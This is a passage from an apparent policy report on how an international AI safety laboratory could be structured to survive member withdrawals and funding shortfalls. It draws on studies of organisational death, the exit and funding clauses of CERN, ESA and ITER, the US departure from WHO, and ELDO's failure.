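The effects for founders and powerful states lose statistical significance when the researchers date an exit from the year it takes effect instead of the year it is announced. The main data also end in 2014, with a check up to 2020, so they do not cover the aftermath of the American withdrawals of 2026. Many departures at once could be more damaging than the same number spread over a century, because the remaining donors would have to fill several gaps at the same time.

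The same researchers had earlier found that states leave mainly because their preferences diverge from those of other members, or because other states have left. Nationalism did not predict withdrawal between 1975 and 2014. If departures spread in this way, they would further weaken the protection a lab gets from having many members.

### Recessions and rival organisations

Few international organisations seem to close because of economic downturns. Debre and Dijkstra tested whether falling economic output among members made an organisation more likely to close and found no effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite other research from 2024 that links economic crises to longer survival.

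That research covers 448 organisations between 1970 and 2014, of which 73 died. It counts currency, banking and government debt crises among each organisation's members. The effect was clearest for currency crises and for organisations that do economic work. This makes sense because a crisis can remind members why they created such a body. Some critics thought the International Monetary Fund was no longer useful in the mid-2000s, but governments turned to it again after the 2008 crash.

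An AI lab would be unlikely to get the same benefit. The researchers found no effect for organisations with narrow, non-economic tasks, and a currency crisis gives finance ministers no new reason to want model evaluations. A serious AI incident might give governments such a reason, but these data cannot test this. The lack of an effect on closure also does not show how much funding members cut.

Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, finds that among 534 organisations, those whose tasks overlapped more with existing bodies tended to survive longer, but only when they shared members with those bodies. Powerful states appear to drive this result. They like to have several places to pursue the same issue so that they can choose whichever suits them.

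A lab might therefore coexist well with national AI institutes and UN bodies. Its members could also keep it open as a spare venue while taking important work elsewhere. Overlap does not always help, however, as competition with UNESCO contributed to the informatics bureau's end.

### National agencies and elections

These international studies offer little direct evidence on changes of government. Research on American agencies offers more.

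Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the US federal government in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. Kaufman thought agencies survive partly because their staff fight for them. Debre and Dijkstra quote his remark that agencies are not "helpless, passive pawns", and their own finding about staff numbers extends his argument to international bodies.

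But comparing two dates misses every agency that began after the first and ended before the second. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed agencies from their creation and found that 62 percent of those created since 1946 had ended by 1997. The two results differ so much partly because Kaufman's method left out many young agencies, which are fragile.

Lewis also found that an agency is more likely to be terminated when its opponents gain power, as Moe's theory of political uncertainty would predict. Lewis and Daniel Carpenter later added budgets to the explanation in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004). They argue that politicians learn only gradually whether an agency is worth keeping, and that tight budgets affect how long they are willing to wait.

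American agencies seem less likely to survive than international organisations. A plausible reason is that a government can close its own agency alone, while closing a joint organisation usually requires several governments to agree. This suggests that an international lab would be harder to close than a national institute. But a new government could still withhold its own contribution without anyone's agreement, and Lewis's finding is a reason to expect that some would.

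### Organisations that are alive on paper

Most of the international studies count an organisation as alive if it has at least three member states, a secretariat with an address, and a full meeting at least once every ten years. By this definition, an AI lab could count as surviving even after it had dismissed its researchers and sold its computers.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray found that about half of the regional economic organisations she examined were working properly and a tenth were dead. Nearly two in five were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals.

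Organisations that become inactive sometimes resume their work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, citing Gray, reports that the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn in the chair, and resumed in 2012. An AI lab probably could not pick up where it left off after a two-year gap, though a trade organisation perhaps can after eighteen years.

Gray found that the quality of an organisation's staff, and their freedom to act without constant approval from its members, best explained whether it stayed active. This is consistent with Debre and Dijkstra's result, which concerned the number of staff.

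Gray's figures come from economic bodies, so the share of laboratories that become zombies may differ from two in five. Trade organisations often exist partly for diplomatic show, which costs little to maintain. A laboratory with expensive equipment may be less able to stay open for decades while achieving little, and could close sooner.

None of these studies measures redirection, so an organisation that governments had redirected would appear in the data as a healthy survivor.

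### Why an AI lab cannot simply borrow these odds

Founders might be tempted to combine the encouraging results by starting from a hazard of 1.1 percent a year, cutting it by 40 percent because the lab is scientific, and cutting the remainder by 80 percent because it has a large staff. That would leave a hazard of about 0.13 percent a year and give the lab a 97 percent chance of lasting twenty years.

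Features such as a large staff and strong powers overlap, and they may not cause an organisation to survive. Governments that care about an organisation give it more staff and stronger powers, and they also keep funding it. Because of this selection problem, staff size would predict survival even if hiring more people did nothing to extend the organisation's life. Debre and Dijkstra accept that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them. Hiring a fifty-first employee would therefore not by itself protect a lab from closure.

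Controlling for other traits only partly solves the problem. Researchers can record how many members an organisation has and what it works on, but they can't easily measure how much ministers wanted it when they founded it. A convincing test would need organisations whose designs differed for reasons unrelated to their political support, but governments rarely choose at random which organisations to found by treaty.

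The "technical and scientific" category is also only loosely comparable to an AI safety lab. It covers bodies that set postal and telecommunications standards as well as those that do research, and few of the organisations in these data are laboratories. A standards body can run on a modest budget and becomes harder to abandon as more countries adopt its rules, whereas a lab needs new equipment and new results every few years. Some of the low hazard for technical bodies may come from advantages that an AI lab would have only if companies and governments came to depend on its test methods.

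A reasonable starting estimate for the lab's risk of closure is about 1 percent a year. Its scientific work could lower that figure, and its political importance could raise it. The risk of becoming a zombie needs a separate, probably higher estimate, and the statistics provide no figure for the risk of redirection.

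## What founding agreements say about leaving

Most of the organisations that Debre and Dijkstra studied had an exit clause, but such clauses differ widely in how soon a member may leave and what it then owes. Four large scientific projects show the range.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which created the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, barred members from giving notice of withdrawal until it had been in force for seven years. Members of the European Space Agency (ESA) had to wait six years, according to *Article XXIV*, a copy of ESA's exit clause on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA. The parties to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, had to wait ten years under their 2006 agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application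 of the Agreement* (2006).

Under the International Space Station agreement, a partner may leave at any time with a year's notice (JAXA, *Article 28 Withdrawal*, 1998). The agreement's funding article, reproduced in English in the Dutch government's official gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1998), also makes payment depend on "the availability of appropriated funds".

| | CERN | ESA | ITER | Space station |
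|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | September 1961 | October 1986 | October 2017 | Any time |
| When the exit takes effect | End of the next financial year | End of the next financial year | End of the next financial year | At least one year later |
| What a leaver still owes | Contributions until it leaves, including any minimum period for a programme | Its share of contracts already placed, and compensation for agency property lost on its territory | Its full share of construction, plus a share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | Whatever the partners negotiate, with special duties for Canada |
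| May the host leave? | Yes | Yes, but it may owe compensation | No | The station has no host |
| Does payment depend on appropriations? | No | No | No | Yes |

### How the clauses work

The waiting period starts when the treaty takes effect, not when a state joins. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (1981) gives 30 October 1980 as the date ESA's treaty took effect, so ESA members have been free to give notice since October 1986. A state that joined CERN tomorrow could give notice within weeks, unless CERN's Council had set a minimum period for the programmes it joined. The wait therefore protects an organisation mainly in its first decade, when it is most fragile. A seven-year wait is long enough to include a general election in almost every democracy. An AI lab could apply the wait to later members too by starting each member's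 waiting period on the day it joins.

A state that gives notice to leave CERN on 1 January remains a member for two more years, while one that gives notice on 31 December remains for only one. If a lab had the same rule, the difference for a member paying €30 million a year would be almost €30 million. A fixed two-year notice period would remove the incentive to give notice in December.

CERN's members can also leave part of the organisation. Each state chooses its programmes and pays only for those, although it must take part in at least one basic programme. In an AI lab with this arrangement, a government that dislikes research on loss of control could stop funding that research and keep paying for common test methods. The lab would keep a member and some income, but governments could use the arrangement to cut off money for research they dislike.

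ITER's heavy exit bill makes sense for a reactor, because a half-built one is of little use. ESA's rule would suit an AI lab better. Under that rule, if a member with a 15 percent share left while the lab still owed €100 million on a computing contract, the member would have to pay €15 million of it.

The space station agreement has an unusual rule for Canada, whose contribution it calls essential. If Canada leaves, it must make sure that the United States can still operate the Canadian equipment, and it must hand over drawings, software and spare parts on request. The two countries would negotiate compensation. Founders could write a similar rule for a member that supplied the lab's main computing cluster.

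Access to AI models would be harder to secure by treaty. CERN's members may withhold information for security reasons, and neither ITER's nor the space station's agreement requires a state to transfer technology against its own export laws. Governments would almost certainly want the same exceptions in a treaty on AI. A member government could then cut off the lab's access to models from its country's companies without leaving the lab or missing a payment.

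Under the condition about appropriations, a government whose legislature refuses money for the space station has broken no promise, so long as it made its "best efforts" and consulted the other partners. A state whose parliament refuses money for CERN, however, is in breach, and it loses its vote once it owes more than the current and previous years' contributions combined, unless two thirds of the members accept that it could not help missing the payments. Two thirds can also expel it, though expulsion only completes the departure of a state that has stopped paying.

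A member that breaches the agreement by failing to pay still owes the money, and a friendlier government might pay it later. The United States accepted ITER's articles, which contain no condition about appropriations, so it may not need such a condition to join a lab.

### Companies, memoranda and networks

Founders can set up a company instead of a full treaty organisation. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a non-profit company under German law. Research bodies from the participating countries hold its shares, and a convention between their governments supports it. A company can hire staff and buy equipment like any other employer, but it is subject to the host country's ordinary law, which the host's parliament can change. Directors of a German company must also file for insolvency if it cannot pay its debts, whereas a treaty organisation can keep operating for years while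 a member's contributions go unpaid. A company is therefore probably more likely to close outright and less likely to become a zombie organisation.

Agencies or ministries can sign a memorandum of understanding without asking parliament. The space station partners used only memoranda for the design phase that began in 1985. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) explains that the partners later wanted a commitment from governments, partly because each would have to spend billions over many years. A lab costing €200 million a year would be small enough to tempt ministries to sign only a memorandum, which a new minister could drop as easily as the UK's joint statement with Norway.

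An informal network is even easier to leave. It usually has no legal personality, so it cannot own computers, sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. A member or outside body has to do these things for it, and the network then depends on that body's survival.

The main drawback of a treaty is delay. Governments signed the space station agreement in January 1998, but it took effect for Norway, Spain, the Netherlands and several other European states only in June 2005, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. The database lists no ratification by the UK. ITER's founders dealt with the delay by applying their agreement provisionally, which allowed the organisation to hire staff, sign contracts and apply for licences in the European Union before every party had ratified the agreement. An AI lab could start the same way.

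### Protection from the host

A treaty organisation usually has immunities, which limit what national courts, police and tax authorities can do to it. ITER's members must grant the organisation, its property and its staff whatever immunities they need for their work. Such an organisation also signs a headquarters agreement with its host state to settle the details. CERN has had one with Switzerland since 1955, according to its *Tripartite agreement* on radiation safety.

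Such agreements commonly keep police out of the buildings, protect files from seizure and make it easier for foreign staff to get visas. Without these protections, a host government that turned against an AI lab could demand its unpublished test results, or a company could ask a local court to block a finding about its model. But legal immunity might also make it harder for people the lab had harmed to sue it. ITER's members must therefore waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests.

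An organisation with immunity can still have to follow some local laws. ITER must follow French rules on nuclear safety, licensing and the environment. CERN negotiated its radiation safety rules with France and Switzerland. A host country could require a licence for any building that holds dangerous AI models, then delay granting it. The founders would need to agree in advance which national rules apply to the lab and who settles disputes about them.

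The ITER agreement also bars the host party from withdrawing, but that party is Euratom, the European atomic energy community, not France. An AI lab hosted by a single country would have no larger body behind the promise, so ESA's rule on compensation might be a useful addition. No clause can make a host cooperate, and a lab that could not get visas or electricity would be in trouble however strong its immunities were.

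The founding agreements of CERN and ITER forbid staff to take instructions from governments, and forbid governments to try to influence them. This gives a director grounds to refuse a minister's request, but less protection against the members acting together, since two thirds of CERN's members can dismiss a director-general or change the definition of a programme. However, CERN's convention also requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. An amendment to the convention needs every member's acceptance, so a single state can block a change to either rule. The treaty for an AI lab could protect the lab's freedom to publish in the same way, if it also defined the exceptions for dangerous information.

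### The United States leaves the World Health Organization

The founders of the World Health Organization (WHO) omitted an exit clause because they wanted every country to take part in fighting disease. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress insisted on the right to leave with one year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations in full for the current fiscal year. The other members accepted this condition, and no other state has the same right.

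President Trump has used it twice. His first notice, in 2020, would have taken effect on 6 July 2021. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out that a new administration could retract it before then, and President Biden did. Trump gave the second notice at the start of a term. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of withdrawal, records that the government notified the UN on 22 January 2025 and that the exit would take effect exactly a year later.

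If a government serves a full four-year term, a one-year notice period guarantees an election before the country leaves only when the government gives notice in its final year. A two-year period would cover the second half of the term. The lab would need a four-year period to ensure that voters always had a say before their country left, and few governments would agree to that.

In 2025 the United States observed the notice period only formally. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a government statement, confirms that the country stopped funding WHO and withdrew all its personnel during the year. Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026) reports WHO's view that the United States still owed $260.6 million in assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025. Half of that was for 2024, under President Biden, so a government that wanted to stay in WHO had also failed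 to pay.

Congress had not approved the 2025 contribution either. The House and Senate disagreed about it, and the spending bill had still not passed when Trump announced the withdrawal, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. The government later said it could leave without paying. Michigan Public (2026) notes that this contradicts the 1948 text and quotes the health law scholar Lawrence Gostin, who calls leaving without paying "unlawful". But Gostin saw nothing to stop the president, because nobody had sued and Congress was not trying to intervene.

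Even full payment would have replaced only part of the lost money. Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* puts the expected American total for 2024 and 2025 at $750.9 million. About two thirds of that was voluntary contributions, which the 1948 condition did not clearly protect. WHO cut its next base budget by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

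The other members' one real sanction was to suspend the American vote. In May 2026 they agreed to do so from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, as Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports. This can put pressure on a state that wants to influence WHO's decisions. Iran paid enough of its arrears to keep its vote, but the United States did not attend the meeting.

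Refusing to recognise a member's exit may be more useful. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that the United States is still legally a member because it has not met the payment condition for leaving. When seven Soviet-bloc states announced they were leaving in 1949 and 1950, WHO treated them as "inactive members". They came back a few years later after paying 5 percent of their back dues, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*. A future American president could bring the country back the same way, although a discount for returning members also makes it cheaper to stop paying.

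In 2025 Argentina gave notice that it was leaving WHO, though it had no special right to do so. WHO's director-general advised that the notice had no legal effect, but the members were divided. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that they compromised by taking note of Argentina's message and doing nothing further for the time being. Leaving out an exit clause did not keep either country active in WHO, and mainly left the members arguing about who still belonged. An AI lab would do better with a clear exit clause.

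### Sixty-six bodies at once

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 more international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN system and 31 within it. The list includes a forum of highway research laboratories and a study group on lead and zinc, so doing technical work did not protect a body from US withdrawal.

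Leaving meant different things for different bodies. The International Renewable Energy Agency is a treaty organisation with formal members, while the Freedom Online Coalition is a looser group of governments that supports human rights on the internet. Some of the UN entries are offices or departments with no members. For UN bodies, Trump's memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law".

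*Sixty-Six at Once* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, explains that each withdrawal must still follow the rules of the agreement concerned, so one order could not cancel every notice period. The UN climate convention, for example, requires a year's notice, so the United States could not formally leave before January 2027. The coalitions and UN offices often had no notice period. Either way, American officials could stop attending immediately.

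Trump did not ask Congress to approve the departures, and American law does not settle whether a president has to. The International Bar Association's *Trump administration withdraws from dozens of international organisations in unprecedented move* explains that the Constitution does not mention leaving treaties and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. The doubt is greatest for agreements that the Senate approved, such as the climate convention.

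Congress has tried to limit presidents' power to leave treaties. It once required 120 days' warning before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights. The government gave notice of withdrawal in 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2020) defended this by arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A later law forbids a president to leave NATO without approval from the Senate or Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* notes that this law conflicts with the Justice Department's position.

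Supporters of an AI lab could ask Congress to pass a similar law when the United States joined. Such a law would give opponents of withdrawal a stronger argument in court. They would still need someone with the right to sue and a judge willing to decide the case, and winning would keep the United States a member but would not secure funding for the lab.

### What a treaty would add to an AI lab

Suppose the lab combines CERN's notice rule with ESA's rule on contracts, and the waiting period has passed. On 1 July, a new government in the member state that contributes 15 percent of the budget gives notice. The country remains a member for eighteen months and owes €45 million in contributions for that time, plus €15 million for the computing contract. If the government respects the treaty, the lab has those eighteen months to find new members or shrink in an orderly way.

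If the government behaves as the United States did towards WHO, the lab immediately loses €30 million a year and is left with unpaid dues. Under CERN's voting rule, the member could pay nothing and still vote on the lab's programme for about two years. An AI lab should probably suspend a member's voting rights after one year of missed payments, with an exception for states in a financial crisis.

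If one member left, the treaty would still be valuable to the others. The lab would own its computers and employ its researchers in its own name, so nobody would have to found it again or renegotiate every contract. CERN must dissolve only if it has fewer than five members, but if it closes in debt, the remaining members must cover the deficit. A similar rule could encourage an AI lab's members to leave quickly once closure looked likely. Making leavers pay for contracts already signed would reduce that danger.

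Neither a founding agreement nor a court judgment can make a parliament vote for the money. CERN's members must take unresolved disputes about the convention to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. ITER's members need only consult, mediate or agree on a procedure such as arbitration.

A member can also stay without paying. The Pan American Health Organization, the oldest international health body, was not among the 66 organisations on Trump's list. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reports that it still faced a US proposal to eliminate its funding in September 2026.

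## How funding formulas behave when money is short

The harm a member does by staying but underpaying depends partly on the funding formula, which determines who has to cover the gap and how soon.

### Five ways to pay

Many treaty organisations divide their budgets among members according to national income, but national income doesn't determine the total. If a recession shrinks every member's economy by 5 percent, each still owes the same amount, although its finance ministry has less to spend.

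If only one member's economy shrinks, its share gradually falls and the others pay more. ESA's convention bases contributions on average national income over the latest three years for which statistics exist, and its Council normally revises the scale every three years. If a member's income falls by 10 percent in the last of those years, its average falls by only 3.3 percent, so a contribution of €30 million would drop to about €29 million, but only at the next revision. A member in serious trouble can ask for a temporary reduction, which needs a two-thirds vote. Members outside the eurozone also bear exchange-rate risk because ESA sets contributions in euros. If a country's currency loses 20 percent of its value against the euro, its contribution costs 25 percent more in that currency, quite possibly during a recession.

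Equal shares are simpler. A northwest Atlantic fisheries commission set up in 1949 charged each member government $500, plus an equal share for every panel it joined. That works for a small secretariat. With ten equal members, a €200 million lab would cost each of them €20 million a year, a negligible amount for Germany but a significant one for Kenya. The poorest member's budget therefore limits the size of the lab. The advantage is that no single member pays so much that its departure would close the lab.

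Voluntary pledges are the easiest funding to cut, though they can also rise quickly, as they did for UNIDO after the United States left. Donors tend to prefer visible projects, so a lab that relied on pledges might have plenty of money for a new test programme but too little for accountants.

In-kind contributions, which ITER relies on heavily, have some political protection in a recession because the government spends the money at home and its suppliers will lobby to keep the work. The supplying country also usually bears any cost overrun. But when a member withdraws, the lab loses whatever that member supplied. If it had cash, it could rent other computers, but it couldn't get access to a company's unreleased model from anyone else.

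Governments can also pay in advance by creating an endowment, a fund whose investment returns the lab spends. The Crop Trust, founded in 2004, uses one to support seed banks, which store crop varieties that farmers and breeders may need later. In 2018 it promised the International Rice Research Institute $1.4 million a year in perpetuity. Its target is $850 million, enough to pay out $34 million a year at 4 percent. In the early 2020s, after nearly two decades of fundraising, it had roughly $300 million, which would yield $12 million a year at the same rate.

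At the same 4 percent payout rate, a lab that spends €200 million a year would need an endowment of €5 billion, so the founding ministers would have to raise 25 years of contributions while they were still in office. A partial endowment is more plausible. With €500 million, the lab could spend €20 million a year, enough for about 100 researchers at €200,000 each. No later government could cancel that money, but a market crash could reduce it. If the lab paid out 4 percent of the fund's average value over three years, a lasting 30 percent fall would cut the payout by 10 percent in the first year and by 30 percent in the third.

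| | When a recession hits every member | When a hostile government takes office |
|---|---|---|
| National income scale | Bills barely change, so unpaid contributions grow | It must leave or break an obligation |
| Equal shares | The poorest members fall behind first | It must leave or break an obligation, but the loss is limited to one equal share |
| Voluntary pledges | Many can fall at once | It can stop without breaking any promise |
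| In-kind supply | Domestic suppliers may protect it, but the lab still lacks cash | It can withdraw something the lab cannot replace |
| Endowment | Investment income falls | It cannot take the money back, but need not add more |

### How Europe's first rocket organisation broke down

Members of the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) paid unequal shares, and the organisation depended on each large member for a different part of its rocket. ELDO began with a British spending cut. In April 1960 the British government cancelled Blue Streak, a nearly finished missile, and then proposed using it as the first stage of a European satellite launcher, according to Darling's *ELDO (European Launcher Development Organisation)*. Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia signed the ELDO treaty in 1962.

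Time magazine reported four years later that Britain was to pay 38.79 percent of the costs and build the first stage. France was to pay 23.93 percent and build the second, West Germany was to pay 22.01 percent and build the third, and Italy was to pay 9.78 percent. Each government managed its own stage through its own companies, and ELDO's staff in Paris had little authority over any of them.

By then the estimated cost of the first programme had risen from $196 million to $400 million, and tests were two years late. Because each member paid a fixed percentage, Britain's expected bill rose from about $76 million to $155 million. It had to pay almost 39 percent of every overrun, including those on the French and German stages, which it could not control. The countries building those stages could pass most of their extra costs to the other members, so they had less reason to limit those costs.

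In 1966 Britain threatened to leave the rocket programme. Its officials said they would not keep paying more than a third of the cost of a programme that seemed unable to produce useful results, and they demanded that both the work and the costs be divided differently. A Conservative government had proposed the project and a Labour one was now threatening to quit, but either party would have found the doubled cost hard to accept. The other members kept Britain in by cutting its share to 27 percent, which made the payments fairer but still left nobody in charge of the whole rocket.

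The launches kept failing, mostly because of the upper stages. The Spectator (1970) called ELDO "surely the most preposterous" of Europe's multinational organisations and said it had gone four years without a success. Britain and Italy had left the project in 1969. France and West Germany then paid about 90 percent of the cost of Europa 2, a new version that still needed a British first stage. Europa 2 flew once, in November 1971, and failed. According to The Independent's *Don't worry about one flop on the launch pad*, the final cost was three times the original estimate and the organisation ended in 1974.

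ELDO might have failed under any funding formula because of poor engineering management. But its formula also made each technical problem a diplomatic one, because every delay raised costs for governments that had not caused it.

### A compulsory core and optional programmes

Europe had a second space organisation, ESRO, which built scientific satellites. Its members disagreed about how to divide spending between science and commercially useful satellites. They settled this in two package deals, in 1971 and 1973, which required every member to fund science and added other programmes. New Space Economy's *A History of the European Space Agency 1958 to 1987*, which reproduces the preface of the agency's official history, describes the second deal as the basis for ESA. France got a new rocket, Ariane, West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the American space shuttle, and Britain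 got a satellite for communicating with ships. Each country paid most of the cost of its project.

ESA, which replaced both organisations in 1975, still works this way. Every member pays for the science programme and basic services according to national income, though none has to pay more than 25 percent of the total. Members choose whether to join the optional programmes, which include rockets, Earth observation and human spaceflight. These optional programmes account for about 80 percent of members' contributions, according to ESA's guide for companies.

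Under ESA's convention, members must agree unanimously on the level of compulsory funding for five years at a time. They negotiate the next five-year level towards the end of the third year. A hostile government can therefore veto an increase, but if the talks fail, about two years of agreed funding remain. The yearly budgets within that level need only a two-thirds majority.

ESA's optional programmes are less voluntary than they sound. Once the Council accepts a programme, members have three months to declare that they are not interested, and those that do nothing are counted as intending to take part. The participants then agree on a budget and how to divide it. Unless they all decide otherwise, each must pay at least a quarter of its percentage share of the compulsory budget. A member with a 15 percent share, for example, would have to pay at least 3.75 percent of the programme's budget.

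Once a country has joined an ESA programme, it can leave only at the start of a new phase or if costs exceed the budget by more than 20 percent, unless it leaves ESA altogether. It must still pay its share of the spending that participants have already authorised for the current phase. Under this rule, Britain could have left ELDO's rocket programme once the cost passed about $235 million, long before it reached $400 million. Letting members leave early gives managers a reason to control costs, and governments don't have to threaten the whole organisation.

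An AI lab could adopt the same structure, but the 80–20 split would be risky. A member paying €30 million might owe only €6 million for the compulsory part, and a new government could let the other €24 million lapse as each phase ended. The country would still keep its seat and its vote on the compulsory part. Founders would do better to require members to fund everything the lab cannot do without, which probably includes its permanent researchers and a minimum amount of computing.

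### The latest subscriptions

ESA's members meet about every three years to pledge money. In November 2025 they pledged €22.3 billion, the largest total in the agency's history. ESA (2025) calculates that this was 31 percent more than in 2022, or 17 percent after inflation. The compulsory science budget is to grow by 3.5 percent a year above inflation.

The agency received almost exactly what it had requested. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) reports that members usually grant 90 to 93 percent of what it requests. Britain, Sweden and Romania reduced their contributions this time, but others made up the difference. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* lists Britain's cut as one of the two largest.

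According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), members covered €2,976 million of the €3,773 million requested for human and robotic exploration, or 79 percent. Exploration had no minimum funding threshold, but it would have narrowly missed the 80 percent threshold that some ESA programmes have. A small satellite-imaging programme with a defence purpose attracted €167 million for a first phase budgeted at €100 million. Members had plenty of money in total, but they distributed it differently from how the agency had planned. An AI lab with many optional programmes could likewise have a record funding year and still be short of money for its least popular research.

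Some optional programmes, or parts of them, depend mainly on one or two governments. Spain pays the full €325 million for one group of satellites in the new imaging programme, and Belgium and Switzerland supply almost three quarters of a €1.8 billion fund for scientific instruments. ESA can continue this work while those governments are willing to pay, but it lacks the protection of having many funders.

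Germany is ESA's largest contributor, with €5.4 billion from its federal budget, according to DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025). Aschbacher, ESA's director general, puts Germany's share of the total at 23 percent in *Results of the ESA Ministerial Council Meeting 2025*. Losing Germany would be painful, but ESA would keep about three quarters of its income.

These results come from a year when governments were worried about security and eager to spend on space. They show that ESA's design lets some members pay more when others pay less, but not what would happen if most members needed to cut at once.

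### What geographical return buys and costs

ESA's members also get much of their money back. Under geographical return, a country's companies receive contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of the value of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions

If a country pays 15 percent of the contributions to the European Space Agency (ESA) and its companies win 12 percent of the contracts, its return coefficient is 0.8. The target is 1, and ESA's Council may not set the minimum below 0.8. ESA gives more weight to technologically interesting contracts, so a country cannot get its full return from routine work alone.

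*Relaunching Europe's space economy*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that about 85 percent of contributions come back as contracts. An AI lab with the same rate would return €25.5 million of a €30 million contribution. In the condition for staying, R would rise from €8 million to €25.5 million, and with research benefits of €15 million, the member would stay even if leaving cost nothing. This calculation overstates the benefit, because the companies would have to do the work and might otherwise have found other customers. Still, the contracts give a finance minister a reason to keep paying even if the research seems unimportant.

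Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* argues that geographical return guarantees public funding that would be hard to replace. Eurospace represents the companies that receive the contracts, so it has an interest in defending the system. But governments also keep much of their space money out of ESA. In 2022 they contributed €4.6 billion to it, while national bodies kept €6.3 billion, according to ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024). Without guaranteed contracts, some governments would probably keep more.

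The drawbacks come mainly from restricting who can compete. ESA sometimes limits a tender to companies from particular countries. Bruegel argues that a country may then have only one suitable firm, which wins everything set aside for that country, and that companies form large consortia to satisfy the quotas instead of competing with each other. It quotes Pierre Godart, the head of ArianeGroup Germany, as saying of suppliers that perform badly, "I cannot change them". Zervos (2017) adds in *The European space-industrial complex* that ESA's involvement in choosing subcontractors makes it harder to hold the main contractor responsible for the result.

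No study cited here estimates how much geographical return adds to costs, and a convincing estimate would need to compare similar space projects with and without it. There is indirect evidence from ordinary public contracts. Aagaard and Linaa (2024), in *The impact of competition for public contracts on public finances*, studied more than 2,000 Danish tenders and found that authorities paid less when more firms bid. Satellites differ from school meals and road repairs, and few companies can build them under any rules, so the Danish result supports the idea that geographical return raises costs but doesn't show by how much.

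Ariane 6, Europe's current large rocket, is a poor test of geographical return. It first flew in 2024, four years late, and it costs more than its American competitor, but the delay cannot simply be attributed to the rule. Oxera's *Moonshots and market failures* describes Ariane 6 as the programme on which ESA moved away from geographical return to reduce costs, although Godart's complaint suggests that the move was incomplete.

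Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended abolishing geographical return, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*, but ESA has chosen to loosen it instead. In a competition for new rockets, main contractors may pick the best team from any member country and may change the subcontractors later. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some in the industry doubt governments will accept this. A related idea is to hold the competition before asking each government to pay according to what its companies win.

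Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much extra money it attracts. If it raised an AI lab's costs by 10 percent and its income by 20 percent, the lab could do about 9 percent more work. If costs rose by 10 percent and income didn't change, the lab would do about 9 percent less.

An AI lab would also have fewer contracts to distribute among its members than a space agency, because salaries would take much of its budget and few countries have companies that make advanced AI chips. Choosing researchers by nationality would be a bad way to compensate members. The lab could instead spread data centres, research grants and visiting posts among them, and let their universities compete for the grants.

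### When a large payer leaves

This report's own example uses invented probabilities. Suppose a lab fails if its income drops below 70 percent of its budget, and each member has an independent 20 percent chance of leaving over a given period.

With eleven equal payers, the lab survives if three leave, because it still has 73 percent of its income. It fails if four or more leave, and the chance of that is about 16 percent.

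Now suppose one host pays 5/11 of the budget and six other members pay 1/11 each. If the host leaves, the lab has only 55 percent of its income and fails. If the host stays, the lab fails only if at least four of the other six leave, which has a chance of about 1.7 percent. The total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.017 ≈ 0.21

or about 21 percent, nearly all of it from the host.

On average, the lab would keep 80 percent of its income under either arrangement. The host-heavy lab is riskier because so much of its income depends on the host's decision to stay. But a host has more reason to stay than other members do, and if its chance of leaving were below about 15 percent, the host-heavy lab would be safer.

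A cap on contributions doesn't necessarily make the lab more likely to survive. Suppose the founders apply ESA's 25 percent limit to the host, and the six other members pay 12.5 percent each. The lab can now survive losing the host alone, but it closes if it loses the host and one other member, or any three of the others. The chance of failure is about 23 percent, slightly higher than without the cap. The cap makes the lab less dependent on the host but more dependent on the other members, so it needs to be combined with a larger membership.

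Lower fixed costs would help more. If the lab could continue on half its budget, the chance of failure with eleven equal payers would fall from 16 percent to about 1 percent. With the uncapped host, the chance would fall only to about 15 percent, because losing the host and one other member would still close the lab.

### Why a shared recession is different

These calculations assume that members decide independently, which is unrealistic in a recession.

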